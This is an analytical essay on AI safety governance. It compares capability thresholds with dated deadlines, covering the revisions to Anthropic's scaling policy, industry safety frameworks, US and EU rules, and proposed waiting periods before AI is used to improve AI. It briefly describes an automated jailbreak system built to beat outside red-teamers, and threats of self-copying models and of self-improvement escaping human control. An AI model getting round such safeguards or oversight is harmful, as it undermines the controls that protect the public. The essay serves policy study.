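Congress dealt with a similar temptation in banking by limiting supervisors' discretion to leave a failing bank open. Anthropic instead kept the decision for itself and made the consequences of crossing a threshold milder. A company can report a dangerous ability more honestly when the report won't force it to stop work, but the report then does less to restrain the company.

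### How the thresholds moved

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had reached its ninth version by July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of every revision, and the revisions changed the thresholds or what Anthropic had to do when a model reached them.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model able to survive and copy itself on its own would now prompt more testing, not automatic protections; regular testing could be less frequent |
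| 2.1, March 2025 | Added the higher weapons threshold; split the AI-research threshold in two; dropped a promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause and the lower AI-research threshold |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarified that AI had to double the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers |
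| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Decided that the AI-research threshold isn't met while overall progress is steady or slowing |

Some of the revisions fixed real problems. Under the first version, Anthropic had to test its models every three months, and found that this schedule favored frequent tests over good ones. Version 3.2, which is not in the table, tightened oversight by letting the trust that helps govern the company request outside reviews. Three of the changes deserve more suspicion because they came just as a requirement was about to apply.

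The change of May 2025 took effect eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The security standard had already exempted the company from protecting against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level was large numbers of amateurs using an unprotected model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. The argument is plausible, although one thief could publish the weights for everybody. Karnofsky says that some staff had thought the standard required protection even against skilled employees with authorized access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. He also thinks the company would probably have met the narrower standard without its new limits on outgoing data, so the change replaced an unrealistic goal with one that required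 little extra work.

Critics focused on the missing tests for the next level. According to a post titled *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company had changed its initial commitment. One reader reasonably asked whether Anthropic had technically broken anything if it was only treating Opus 4 as if it had reached the level. This kind of ambiguity about whether a model has reached a threshold makes it harder to hold a company to its promise.

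Version 3.0 was the biggest change. Earlier versions described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, notes that this implied a pause if Anthropic fell short, and that the new version removes the language. Protection against theft by states is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections. It also promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, though some have dates.

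The new version also removed the lower AI-research threshold and the accompanying duty to write a case that the risks were acceptable. Only two weeks earlier, Anthropic had found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached that threshold. The company was already publishing sabotage reports that covered some of the same material, and the rewrite took far longer than two weeks, since Karnofsky had been pushing for changes for about a year. But the removal still fits the definition of a moving trigger, because the company dropped the threshold as its models approached it. OpenAI was likewise rewriting its framework in August 2026, when Astra was approaching the framework's Critical level.

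The remaining AI-research threshold kept changing. Version 2.2 measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A model would cross the threshold if it compressed two years of such progress into one, which meant growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

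In version 3.4, Anthropic instead looks for twice the pace of the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI. Doubling the pace means squaring the yearly multiple. Suppose, as an invented example, that the fastest such progress was 9-fold a year, and that a chip shortage would now slow it to 3-fold. If AI tools brought it back to 9-fold, they would have doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because progress would be no faster than before. Progress would have to reach 81-fold a year.

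Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the beginning of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is weak evidence of that. But an AI system could do half the work of advancing AI, with all the risks of relying on it, without crossing the threshold. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 was that one company can't keep the world safe by stopping alone. A company that paused while others continued would lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is the situation in the model where each trader loses money by acting before the others.

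Anthropic's old policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards in some circumstances, and Williams and Freund trace how this escape clause grew. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

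In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind took much the same position in February 2025 as Anthropic did a year later. It presented the protections in its framework as recommendations for the industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

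OpenAI's clause is easier for outsiders to check because a release is public. Anthropic could have used its clause based on a guess about what a rival was about to build. But any of these clauses can lead several companies to loosen their safeguards one after another, since each company that does so gives the next a reason to do the same.

Version 3.0 reversed the clause. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to promise strong protections and reserve the right to lower them if rivals didn't match them. Now it promises weaker protections and will raise them if rivals raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. The promises in Version 3.4 read as follows.

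| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their protections, and delay as needed until it does |
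| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough to tell whether one of these situations applies. If every company waits for strong evidence about its rivals and, unlike the players in Brussels, can't see what the others are doing, none of them has to act.

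Even so, eleven companies had followed Anthropic in publishing a framework by early 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks in December 2025 against risk management practices from other dangerous industries and gave none more than 35 percent. The scores measure what the documents promise, and the companies may do more or less than that. The spread of frameworks is also poor evidence that reaching a threshold prompts an industry to act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within months of Anthropic's policy, long before any model reached ASL-3, and many of the others had promised one by the Paris summit.

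### The hope of rallying governments

Anthropic had expected that crossing a capability threshold would give it an occasion to call on governments to act. By its own account, this happened to some extent, but far less than it had hoped. California, New York and the European Union began requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. But the US federal government turned toward competitiveness and economic growth, and Anthropic concluded that government action was not happening "organically as AI becomes more capable or crosses certain thresholds."

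Karnofsky thinks the original idea wrongly assumed that a model would cross a single line early enough for companies to prevent serious harm, and late enough for the evidence to convince governments. He now expects a long period in which a developer can't show that its model is safe or persuade anyone that it is dangerous. The World Bank ran into the same problem when it designed pandemic insurance, since indisputable evidence arrived only after people had died.

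Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, is harsher and considers capability thresholds a failed strategy. Around 2023, people worried about AI could ask governments to slow it down immediately, or ask companies and governments to promise action later if a model reached some threshold. He estimates that about 60 percent of the field's talent and money went into the second approach and the tests it required. He thinks it failed because no country really signed up, the few companies that tried something similar regretted it, and nobody worked out how to connect a capability test to a law.

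He thinks direct rules attracted more political support. His examples include a California bill that would have made developers liable for certain harms, and calls from Senator Bernie Sanders and others to stop building data centers. He also sees the EU's AI Act as mostly direct regulation, since its requirements apply whether or not a model has reached a dangerous capability.

Karnofsky agrees that political support for slowing AI has been much weaker than he hoped, but he thinks this counts even more against campaigns for an immediate pause, which made no progress. He argues that testing models and adding safeguards to match has changed how companies behave and shaped laws that passed. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have been a bad trade, because it would have prevented useful safety research while barely reducing the risk of catastrophe. Habryka replied that he had wanted gradual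 restrictions, such as liability and taxes on AI chips, rather than a sudden pause in 2023. He also wanted more people to tell politicians plainly about the danger.

Habryka and Karnofsky are partly measuring different things. Habryka asks how much a policy slows AI down, while Karnofsky asks whether it makes companies safer at the margin. On the narrower question of what legislatures have passed, Karnofsky has the better evidence. California's governor vetoed the liability bill in 2024, and Habryka acknowledges that many opponents of data centers worry about the environment. But Karnofsky concedes that no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause under stated conditions. The laws mostly made the frameworks' paperwork mandatory and let the companies decide what a threshold should trigger.

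Nobody put equal effort into both approaches, so their dispute can't show which would have worked better. It does suggest that thresholds only postponed the argument between believers and skeptics. When Opus 4 might have crossed a threshold, the skeptics had no particular reason to change their minds.

Other observers have focused on whether anyone should still trust a company's promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the rewrite abandons many commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, though the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

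Williams and Freund were more forgiving. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was negative, because going ahead does more damage to a company's reputation if it has promised to pause, and because an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They came to prefer the change because they had never thought a pause likely, and considered it better to admit this than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adopting the new reports, and they point out that Anthropic still grades itself. They add that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

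### A threshold met on a forecast

In an amended prospectus for its sale of shares, filed on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the AI-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the previous version had warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic based the announcement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. On November 9, it had published safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

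A forecast is a sensible way to avoid a trigger that comes too late. If Anthropic had waited until progress had visibly doubled for a year, the self-improvement it was watching for would already have been under way. But forecasts are harder to check than test results, and in October METR's inspectors had struggled to agree on what the evidence they saw at the company meant.

Anthropic's willingness to make the announcement fits Karnofsky's argument that companies report more candidly when the consequences are milder. Version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, requires the company at this point to complete ambitious security projects, keep and analyze records of all critical development work, test its models' behavior and safeguards more thoroughly, and submit a risk report to outside review. It doesn't require a pause unless one of the situations involving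 competitors applies. But investors can sue a company whose prospectus misleads them, so Anthropic's candor may owe as much to its lawyers as to its safety policy.

Less than three weeks later, the company paused the general release of its most advanced new models anyway, so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company's chief executive explained the reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments, and sets out principles for legislation and voluntary steps by Anthropic.

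In February, Karnofsky doubted that any leading company would slow development significantly because of a policy like this one. The November pause doesn't prove him wrong. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause, and although the pause closely followed the announcement about the threshold, the timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other. The pause also applies to releasing models, whereas the threshold concerns AI that speeds up research inside the company, where Anthropic can keep using unreleased models.

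## The record of calendar dates in AI policy

AI companies and governments have also promised safety work by particular dates. They have usually produced the promised documents, though some were late or thin. They have been less reliable at building safeguards, and they have postponed dates too.

### Anthropic's dated goals

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and published a set of safety goals with target dates. This is the closest case to a direct test, because one company tried both capability thresholds and dates, partly on the same security problems. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says that many of the goals require different departments to cooperate, and that announcing them should act as a "forcing function". The company's evidence that this can work is its ASL-3 effort, which prepared for a capability threshold rather than a date.

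| Goal | First target date | Position at the October 19, 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three long-shot security projects | April 1, 2026 | Done, recorded April 2 |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29 |
| First phase of a study of extreme security | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
| Proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Recorded as done July 8 |
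| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Done |
| Keep Claude's training in line with its published principles | October 1, 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside participants do | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6, 2026 |
| Policy proposal on evaluators embedded in AI companies | December 15, 2026 | Open |
| Investigate attacks automatically | January 1, 2027 | Open |
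| Keep central records of critical AI development and use AI to check them | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Policy proposals on the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | Open |
| Harden security across the company | July 1, 2027 | Open |

By October 19, Anthropic had closed seven of these twelve goals. It met five roughly on time, moved one and retired one. That is a good record, but three of the five were a report, a set of proposals and a decision about which projects to start.

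The jailbreak goal produced the best result. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its classifiers, and it wanted an internal method that matched all of them together. It built an automated system and tried it on eight questions about biological weapons against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had needed weeks or months. Anthropic had a working tool twelve weeks before the deadline. But it ran the comparison itself, and the team finished so early that it may not have needed the deadline.

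The prototype for checking outputs tests whether an answer came from a particular set of model weights, which would help reveal that an attacker had tampered with a model. While building it, Anthropic began digitally signing all the text its models produce inside the company, and found one rare, harmless fault as a result.

The study of extreme security went less smoothly. Its first phase was only to list what Anthropic would need to do research on isolated networks, with rough costs and timelines. On May 5, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed this phase by four and a half months so that staff could harden security across the company. It expected that work to do more for safety, although the work wasn't due until July 2027. Early discussions had also made the company skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

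Anthropic delayed the project with the longest lead time in favor of work that would produce results sooner. That may well have been the right choice, but a deadline is supposed to make such a delay harder. By October it had built prototype environments and the inventory, but had done little on the physical security it had originally meant to include.

The retired goal was about alignment, meaning whether Claude behaves as Anthropic intends. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company had promised to keep Claude's published constitution up to date, check a sample of Claude's training data against the constitution, and test its own safety arguments thoroughly. It kept the constitution up to date. It checked the training data but stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It did some testing of its safety arguments, "though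 not as extensively as we had intended". Anthropic announced this 18 days after the target date and said it would think about which goals work best for alignment.

Anthropic had promised to try not to make goals less ambitious just because it couldn't meet them. It gave a sensible reason for stopping the data check but none for falling short on the testing. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it kept that promise, though they do know that it fell short. By contrast, when Anthropic removed its lower AI-research threshold, nobody outside the company could say for certain whether its models had already crossed it.

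One decision suggests that the company doesn't think dates are always necessary. After finishing the data report, it had six weeks to set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't, and it announced that it wouldn't. It was already starting a major project to improve how it kept data for some future models, and it thought other internal processes would keep the work moving well enough.

Anthropic also chose goals it expected to meet. It was "highly confident" about the two due on April 1 and met both. It had only moderate confidence in the jailbreak goal and parts of the alignment goal, and it finished one early and retired the other. None of the dated goals requires the company to stop state-backed thieves, the requirement that had discouraged its staff under the old policy. So the roadmap's better record may have little to do with dates. Anthropic also met the ASL-3 threshold, which was achievable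 too.

The roadmap's dates partly depend on a forecast. Anthropic thought its AI might automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have met most of its goals by then. In November 2026 it announced that it had met its AI-research threshold, which describes a similar development. Two of the January goals were not due for another seven weeks, and the main security goal was not due for almost eight months, so those dates may prove too late.

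### The Seoul deadline

The sixteen companies that promised safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 had almost nine months to write them before the Paris summit opened on February 10, 2025.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the original sixteen companies, already had frameworks. Naver, a South Korean internet company, published its framework that summer. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, xAI and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, published theirs in February 2025, bringing the total to ten of the sixteen. Magic and Nvidia, which joined the pledge later, also published frameworks, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed all twelve in March.

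Nine months later, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the same twelve companies. The deadline had produced a burst of publishing, but no other company that had made the promise published a policy in those nine months. The federal government's year 2000 repairs also slowed after their March 1999 deadline, but by then they were nearly finished.

The eight companies without a framework included Mistral AI in France and all three Chinese companies that had signed, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) noted. IBM had summarized its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for managing severe risks.

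Reviewers judged the companies more harshly than a count of published documents would suggest. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, graded all sixteen original signers after the deadline. Six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them, and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. But the highest grade was a B-, which went to Anthropic, and The Midas Project (2025) found risk thresholds across the industry vague and incomplete. A company could apparently meet all the commitments with a document that committed it to little.

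The companies had promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. By METR's count, only nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the median framework scored 18 percent against the standards of other dangerous industries, and none scored as high as 25 percent for defining how much risk the company would accept. But a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every point would have scored 54 percent, so the frameworks could have been much better.

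A company can meet a deadline without doing the work, as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did in February 2025. The draft it published that month consisted largely of placeholders, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI then set itself a deadline of May 10 for the final version and missed it, according to Çelebi's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025). A fuller version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), is dated August 20, more than three months after the May deadline and six months after the Paris summit.

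These companies faced little more than some criticism for missing the deadline. Meeting it didn't make the promises last, either. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes a safety index in which outside reviewers grade AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published frameworks by the Paris summit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the reviewers said all four had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near dangerous thresholds. The deadline led the companies to write their promises down, but it had passed by the time keeping them might have become expensive.

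### Dated tasks in two US orders

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave federal agencies 150 requirements, many of them with deadlines. A year later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had completed on schedule every action due by then, more than 100 in all.

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) checked these claims against public evidence. The White House said that agencies had completed all 21 requirements due within the first 90 days. HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) confirmed that agencies had fully carried out 11, found partial or unclear progress on eight, and found no conclusive evidence for two. At 180 days, HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* could confirm 49 of 69 requirements, or 71 percent.

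Agencies may have finished some of the unconfirmed tasks. They had good reason to keep some work private, such as assessments of how AI could endanger critical infrastructure. But the Department of Transportation's new working group on AI had no obvious need for secrecy, and the researchers could find nothing about it beyond the White House's announcement.

GAO could look at internal documents and interview officials. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined 13 requirements due by the end of March 2024 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them, though not all on time. One was a framework for deciding which new technologies should get priority in security reviews of cloud services, and the responsible agency didn't issue the final version until June 27.

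Even so, agencies did far better than the 47 percent that Atherley found for deadlines set by Congress. The tasks help explain why. Most of GAO's 13 tasks involved setting up a council or task force, issuing guidance, or reviewing hiring rules, which an agency can do with its own staff in a few months. The president had also ordered the work and could ask about its progress, as OMB did every quarter before 2000.

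Within 90 days of the order, the National Science Foundation launched a pilot program with 10 other agencies and 25 outside partners to give researchers computing power and data. The government also made it easier to hire AI specialists. According to Stanford HAI, agencies moved quickly and reported their progress much more openly than under earlier orders on AI. This counts as mobilization across government, even if most of the tasks were small.

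But the deadlines depended on the president who set them. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and agencies no longer had to finish the remaining tasks.

Trump's own deadlines had a worse start. An order of December 2025 aimed to discourage states from regulating AI. Three of its tasks were due on March 11, 2026, and agencies had not finished or publicly announced any of them by late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when consumer protection law could override state rules on AI, and said its statement would come "very soon". The other two tasks fell to the Commerce Department, which had to identify burdensome state laws and write rules that could deny broadband money to states that had them.

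These tasks were much harder than setting up a council because they raised new legal questions, and agencies needed answers that would survive in court. The missed deadline also delayed a related task for the Federal Communications Commission, which was to begin only 90 days after the Commerce Department had identified the laws. Another part of the order, a proposal for Congress, did come out in March, as a four-page list of priorities.

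The two orders suggest that what a task involves matters more than whether it has a date. An AI company could easily meet a deadline for appointing a head of safety, but it would find it much harder to prove by a deadline that a new model is safe, and might be tempted to submit weak evidence.

### Europe's moving timetable

The European Union's AI Act took effect on August 1, 2024, but its duties begin in stages. The EU kept the dates that mattered most for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, but postponed most of the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI.

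| What the law requires or allows | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2, 2025 | Began on time |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | May 2, 2025 | Published July 10, 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Began on time |
| The European Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Began on time |
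| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants | August 2, 2026 | Moved to December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | Moved to August 2, 2028 |

The code of practice, which tells developers how they can comply, was ten weeks late, so they had only about three weeks to study the final text before their duties began. But the EU didn't postpone the duties, and it backed them with stronger enforcement than any voluntary deadline in AI has had. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

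The high-risk rules were in more trouble because they depended on work that others hadn't finished. Standards bodies were writing detailed instructions for meeting the law's requirements, and national governments had to appoint authorities and set up ways to check products. A legal deadline could force companies to comply, but it couldn't ensure that the standards were ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that postponed the duties, says that the standards and the national arrangements were both late and that complying had become more burdensome than expected.

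In November 2025, the Commission proposed replacing the fixed start date for the duties with a trigger and keeping a later date as a backstop. Depending on the type of system, the duties would start six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other tools were available, and no later than December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028.

A joint committee of the European Parliament rejected the trigger as too uncertain and voted 101 to 9 for fixed dates in March 2026, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026). The Council, which represents national governments, also wanted fixed dates. A Parliament spokesperson told the law firm Pinsent Masons that both institutions hoped fixed dates would make the rules clearer and more predictable.

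In this rare case, legislators had to choose between a trigger and a date for the same duties, and both institutions chose the date. A company can plan its budget around December 2, 2027, but not around a decision that the Commission might make at any time. But the trigger concerned paperwork rather than a dangerous ability, so the choice doesn't show that they would also prefer a date for a danger that might come early.

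The fixed dates were the Commission's backstops, so lawmakers had removed only the chance of an earlier start. If the standards had been ready by December 2, 2026, the Commission's version could have applied the rules to stand-alone systems from June 2, 2027, six months sooner. If the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same choice in 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that work on the standards is continuing.

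The original deadline did mobilize one institution, the legislature. If lawmakers had not changed the law, the high-risk duties would have begun on August 2, 2026, probably without the standards that companies needed. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* described "intense pressure" to finish in time. Talks broke down in late April, but negotiators reached a deal early on May 7 after "another marathon negotiation", according to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the new law took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline.

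The deadline produced a last-minute agreement, as deadlines often do in bargaining experiments, but the agreement was to postpone the deadline. The EU lacked the technical standards and trained inspectors it needed to prepare for the date, though it had the lawyers and votes to change it.

The same deal that relaxed some EU rules also shortened a proposed grace period for labeling AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The Commission had suggested six months for systems already on the market, but lawmakers set the deadline at December 2, 2026. They also added to the Commission's proposal a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

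### Red lines and a contract

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to reach a worldwide agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. More than 200 people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state.

The signers chose the date themselves and had no way to hold governments to it. OMB also chose its own March 1999 deadline, but the agencies that had to meet it answered to the president. A date can still help campaigners organize and embarrass governments that miss it, but this one was much more like the Seoul deadline than a deadline set by law.

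OpenAI and Microsoft had a stronger reason to take their promises seriously, because a lot of money depended on them. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but those rights excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and its board would decide when it had built such a system. The contract therefore contained a capability threshold, and OpenAI stood to gain from deciding that a system had crossed it.

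OpenAI could have been tempted to declare AGI early, and its definition was loose enough to allow that. Karnofsky felt the opposite pressure at Anthropic.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms that made the AGI threshold less important. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

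Microsoft and OpenAI both had expert lawyers and expected AI to keep improving quickly. They still tied Microsoft's most valuable rights to a date rather than to a judgment about capability. Where they kept the capability threshold, they no longer let OpenAI make the final decision on whether it had been met.

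## Rules in which a threshold starts a clock

A rule can combine a threshold with a deadline, so that a measured event starts a clock and someone has a fixed time to act. Nobody has to predict when the event will come, but once it does, the people responsible have a date to work toward. US supervisors, for example, get 90 days to close a bank with almost no capital left, and US fisheries law has used this kind of rule for 30 years. The European Commission wanted a similar rule for high-risk AI, but legislators chose fixed dates instead. In autumn 2026, leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI proposed related rules for slowing AI development.

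### Overfished stocks

The Magnuson-Stevens Act governs fishing in US federal waters. Under the act, a stock, which is a fish population that managers treat as a unit, counts as overfished when it shrinks below a set size, often half the size that would support the largest sustainable catch. Scientists estimate the stock's size from research surveys and catch records, and the National Marine Fisheries Service, a federal agency, uses their estimate to decide whether the stock is overfished.

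If it is, the agency notifies one of eight regional councils, whose members include state officials and people from the fishing industry. The council then has two years to put a recovery plan into effect. If it doesn't submit one, the federal government has nine months to write its own. The plan must rebuild the stock as quickly as possible and within ten years, with exceptions for slow-breeding fish, environmental conditions and international agreements.

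Congress added the ten-year limit in 1996. Until then, the law set no timetable for recovery, and the New England council had let cod decline for years.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Fish Stock Rebuilding Plans in the United States* (National Research Council, 2014) found that 43 percent of stocks with a rebuilding plan had recovered or were making good progress toward recovering within ten years. Another 31 percent were on course to recover if fishing stayed at its reduced level. Overfishing continued in the other 26 percent. The agency's later counts show that 50 stocks were rebuilt between 2000 and the end of 2023, when 47 stocks were on the overfished list. Not all of those 47 are failures of rebuilding, because some had joined the list recently.

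These figures don't show how many stocks would have recovered without the law. Still, managers ended overfishing in about three-quarters of the cases, even though the people who bore the cost had seats on the councils. A fixed duty seems to have led institutions to act when they had good reasons to wait.

The measurement was much less reliable than the duty it triggered. With better data, scientists later concluded that roughly a third of the stocks in the review had not been overfished when the agency said they were. Fishing crews had given up income because of a false alarm. Other stocks have never been assessed well enough to start the clock.

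The ten-year limit has drawn the most criticism, partly because a small difference in how fast a stock can recover can greatly change its deadline. Under the agency's traditional guideline, a stock that could recover within ten years if all fishing stopped must recover by that deadline. A stock that would need longer gets the time it would need without fishing plus one generation of the fish. Suppose two stocks each have a generation of 20 years, and without fishing one would recover in ten years and the other in 11. Managers would have to close the first fishery almost completely, but could take up to 31 years to rebuild the second stock.

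In 2001, scientists found that the stock of darkblotched rockfish, a Pacific species, was in much worse condition than they had thought and could no longer recover in ten years. Because of the cliff, this meant that the ten-year limit stopped applying, and the agency lengthened the recovery schedule and raised the catch limit for 2002. In 2005, a federal appeals court rejected the agency's reasoning.

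Another objection is that managers control fishing but not the weather or how many young fish survive. When a stock recovers more slowly than forecast, a fixed date forces managers to keep cutting the catch, even if fishing is no longer the main problem. The National Research Council thought that plans might work better if they focused on keeping the fishing rate low. Missing the date may also just lead managers to set a later one. Gulf of Maine cod was supposed to recover by 2014, and when it hadn't, managers extended the deadline to 2024, which it also missed.

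The two-year clock has drawn less criticism because writing a plan is something a council can do.

### A waiting period before AI improves AI

AI companies increasingly use their models to help build better models, a process called recursive self-improvement. In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well.

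On November 30 he proposed what he called a speed limit. A company that trains a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait before using that model to make future models more capable. He suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could make much longer. Lifland (2026) quotes the full passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

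Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait for itself. Its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that 14 days is far shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for the law and attributes the gap to competition and investors. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

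Fisheries law gives a council a deadline for finishing its plan. Amodei's rule instead makes a company wait before using a model, and on day 15 Anthropic may use it whether or not anyone has learned anything about it. The wait allows time for safety work but doesn't require any. Amodei's proposed law would separately require risk assessments and outside testing.

The wait would also slow AI progress less than its length suggests, because researchers would keep using the previous model in the meantime, and it would be only slightly worse. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, which Lifland belongs to. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. If longer waits had roughly proportional effects, gaining one of Amodei's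 extra years would take a wait of about six months.

Lifland's estimates are for earlier milestones. He expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He expects a 14-day wait to delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These figures don't independently confirm Gould and Bostock's because they come from the same group's modeling, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

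The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" also leaves room for argument about which models have to wait. A company could release a series of small improvements and say none was significant. Suppose a gain of five points on some index counts as significant, and each new model gains three. If the company compares each model with the one before it, it never has to wait.

The LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more detailed version of the rule, which avoids this problem by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. In the example, the second model would be six points ahead and would have to wait.

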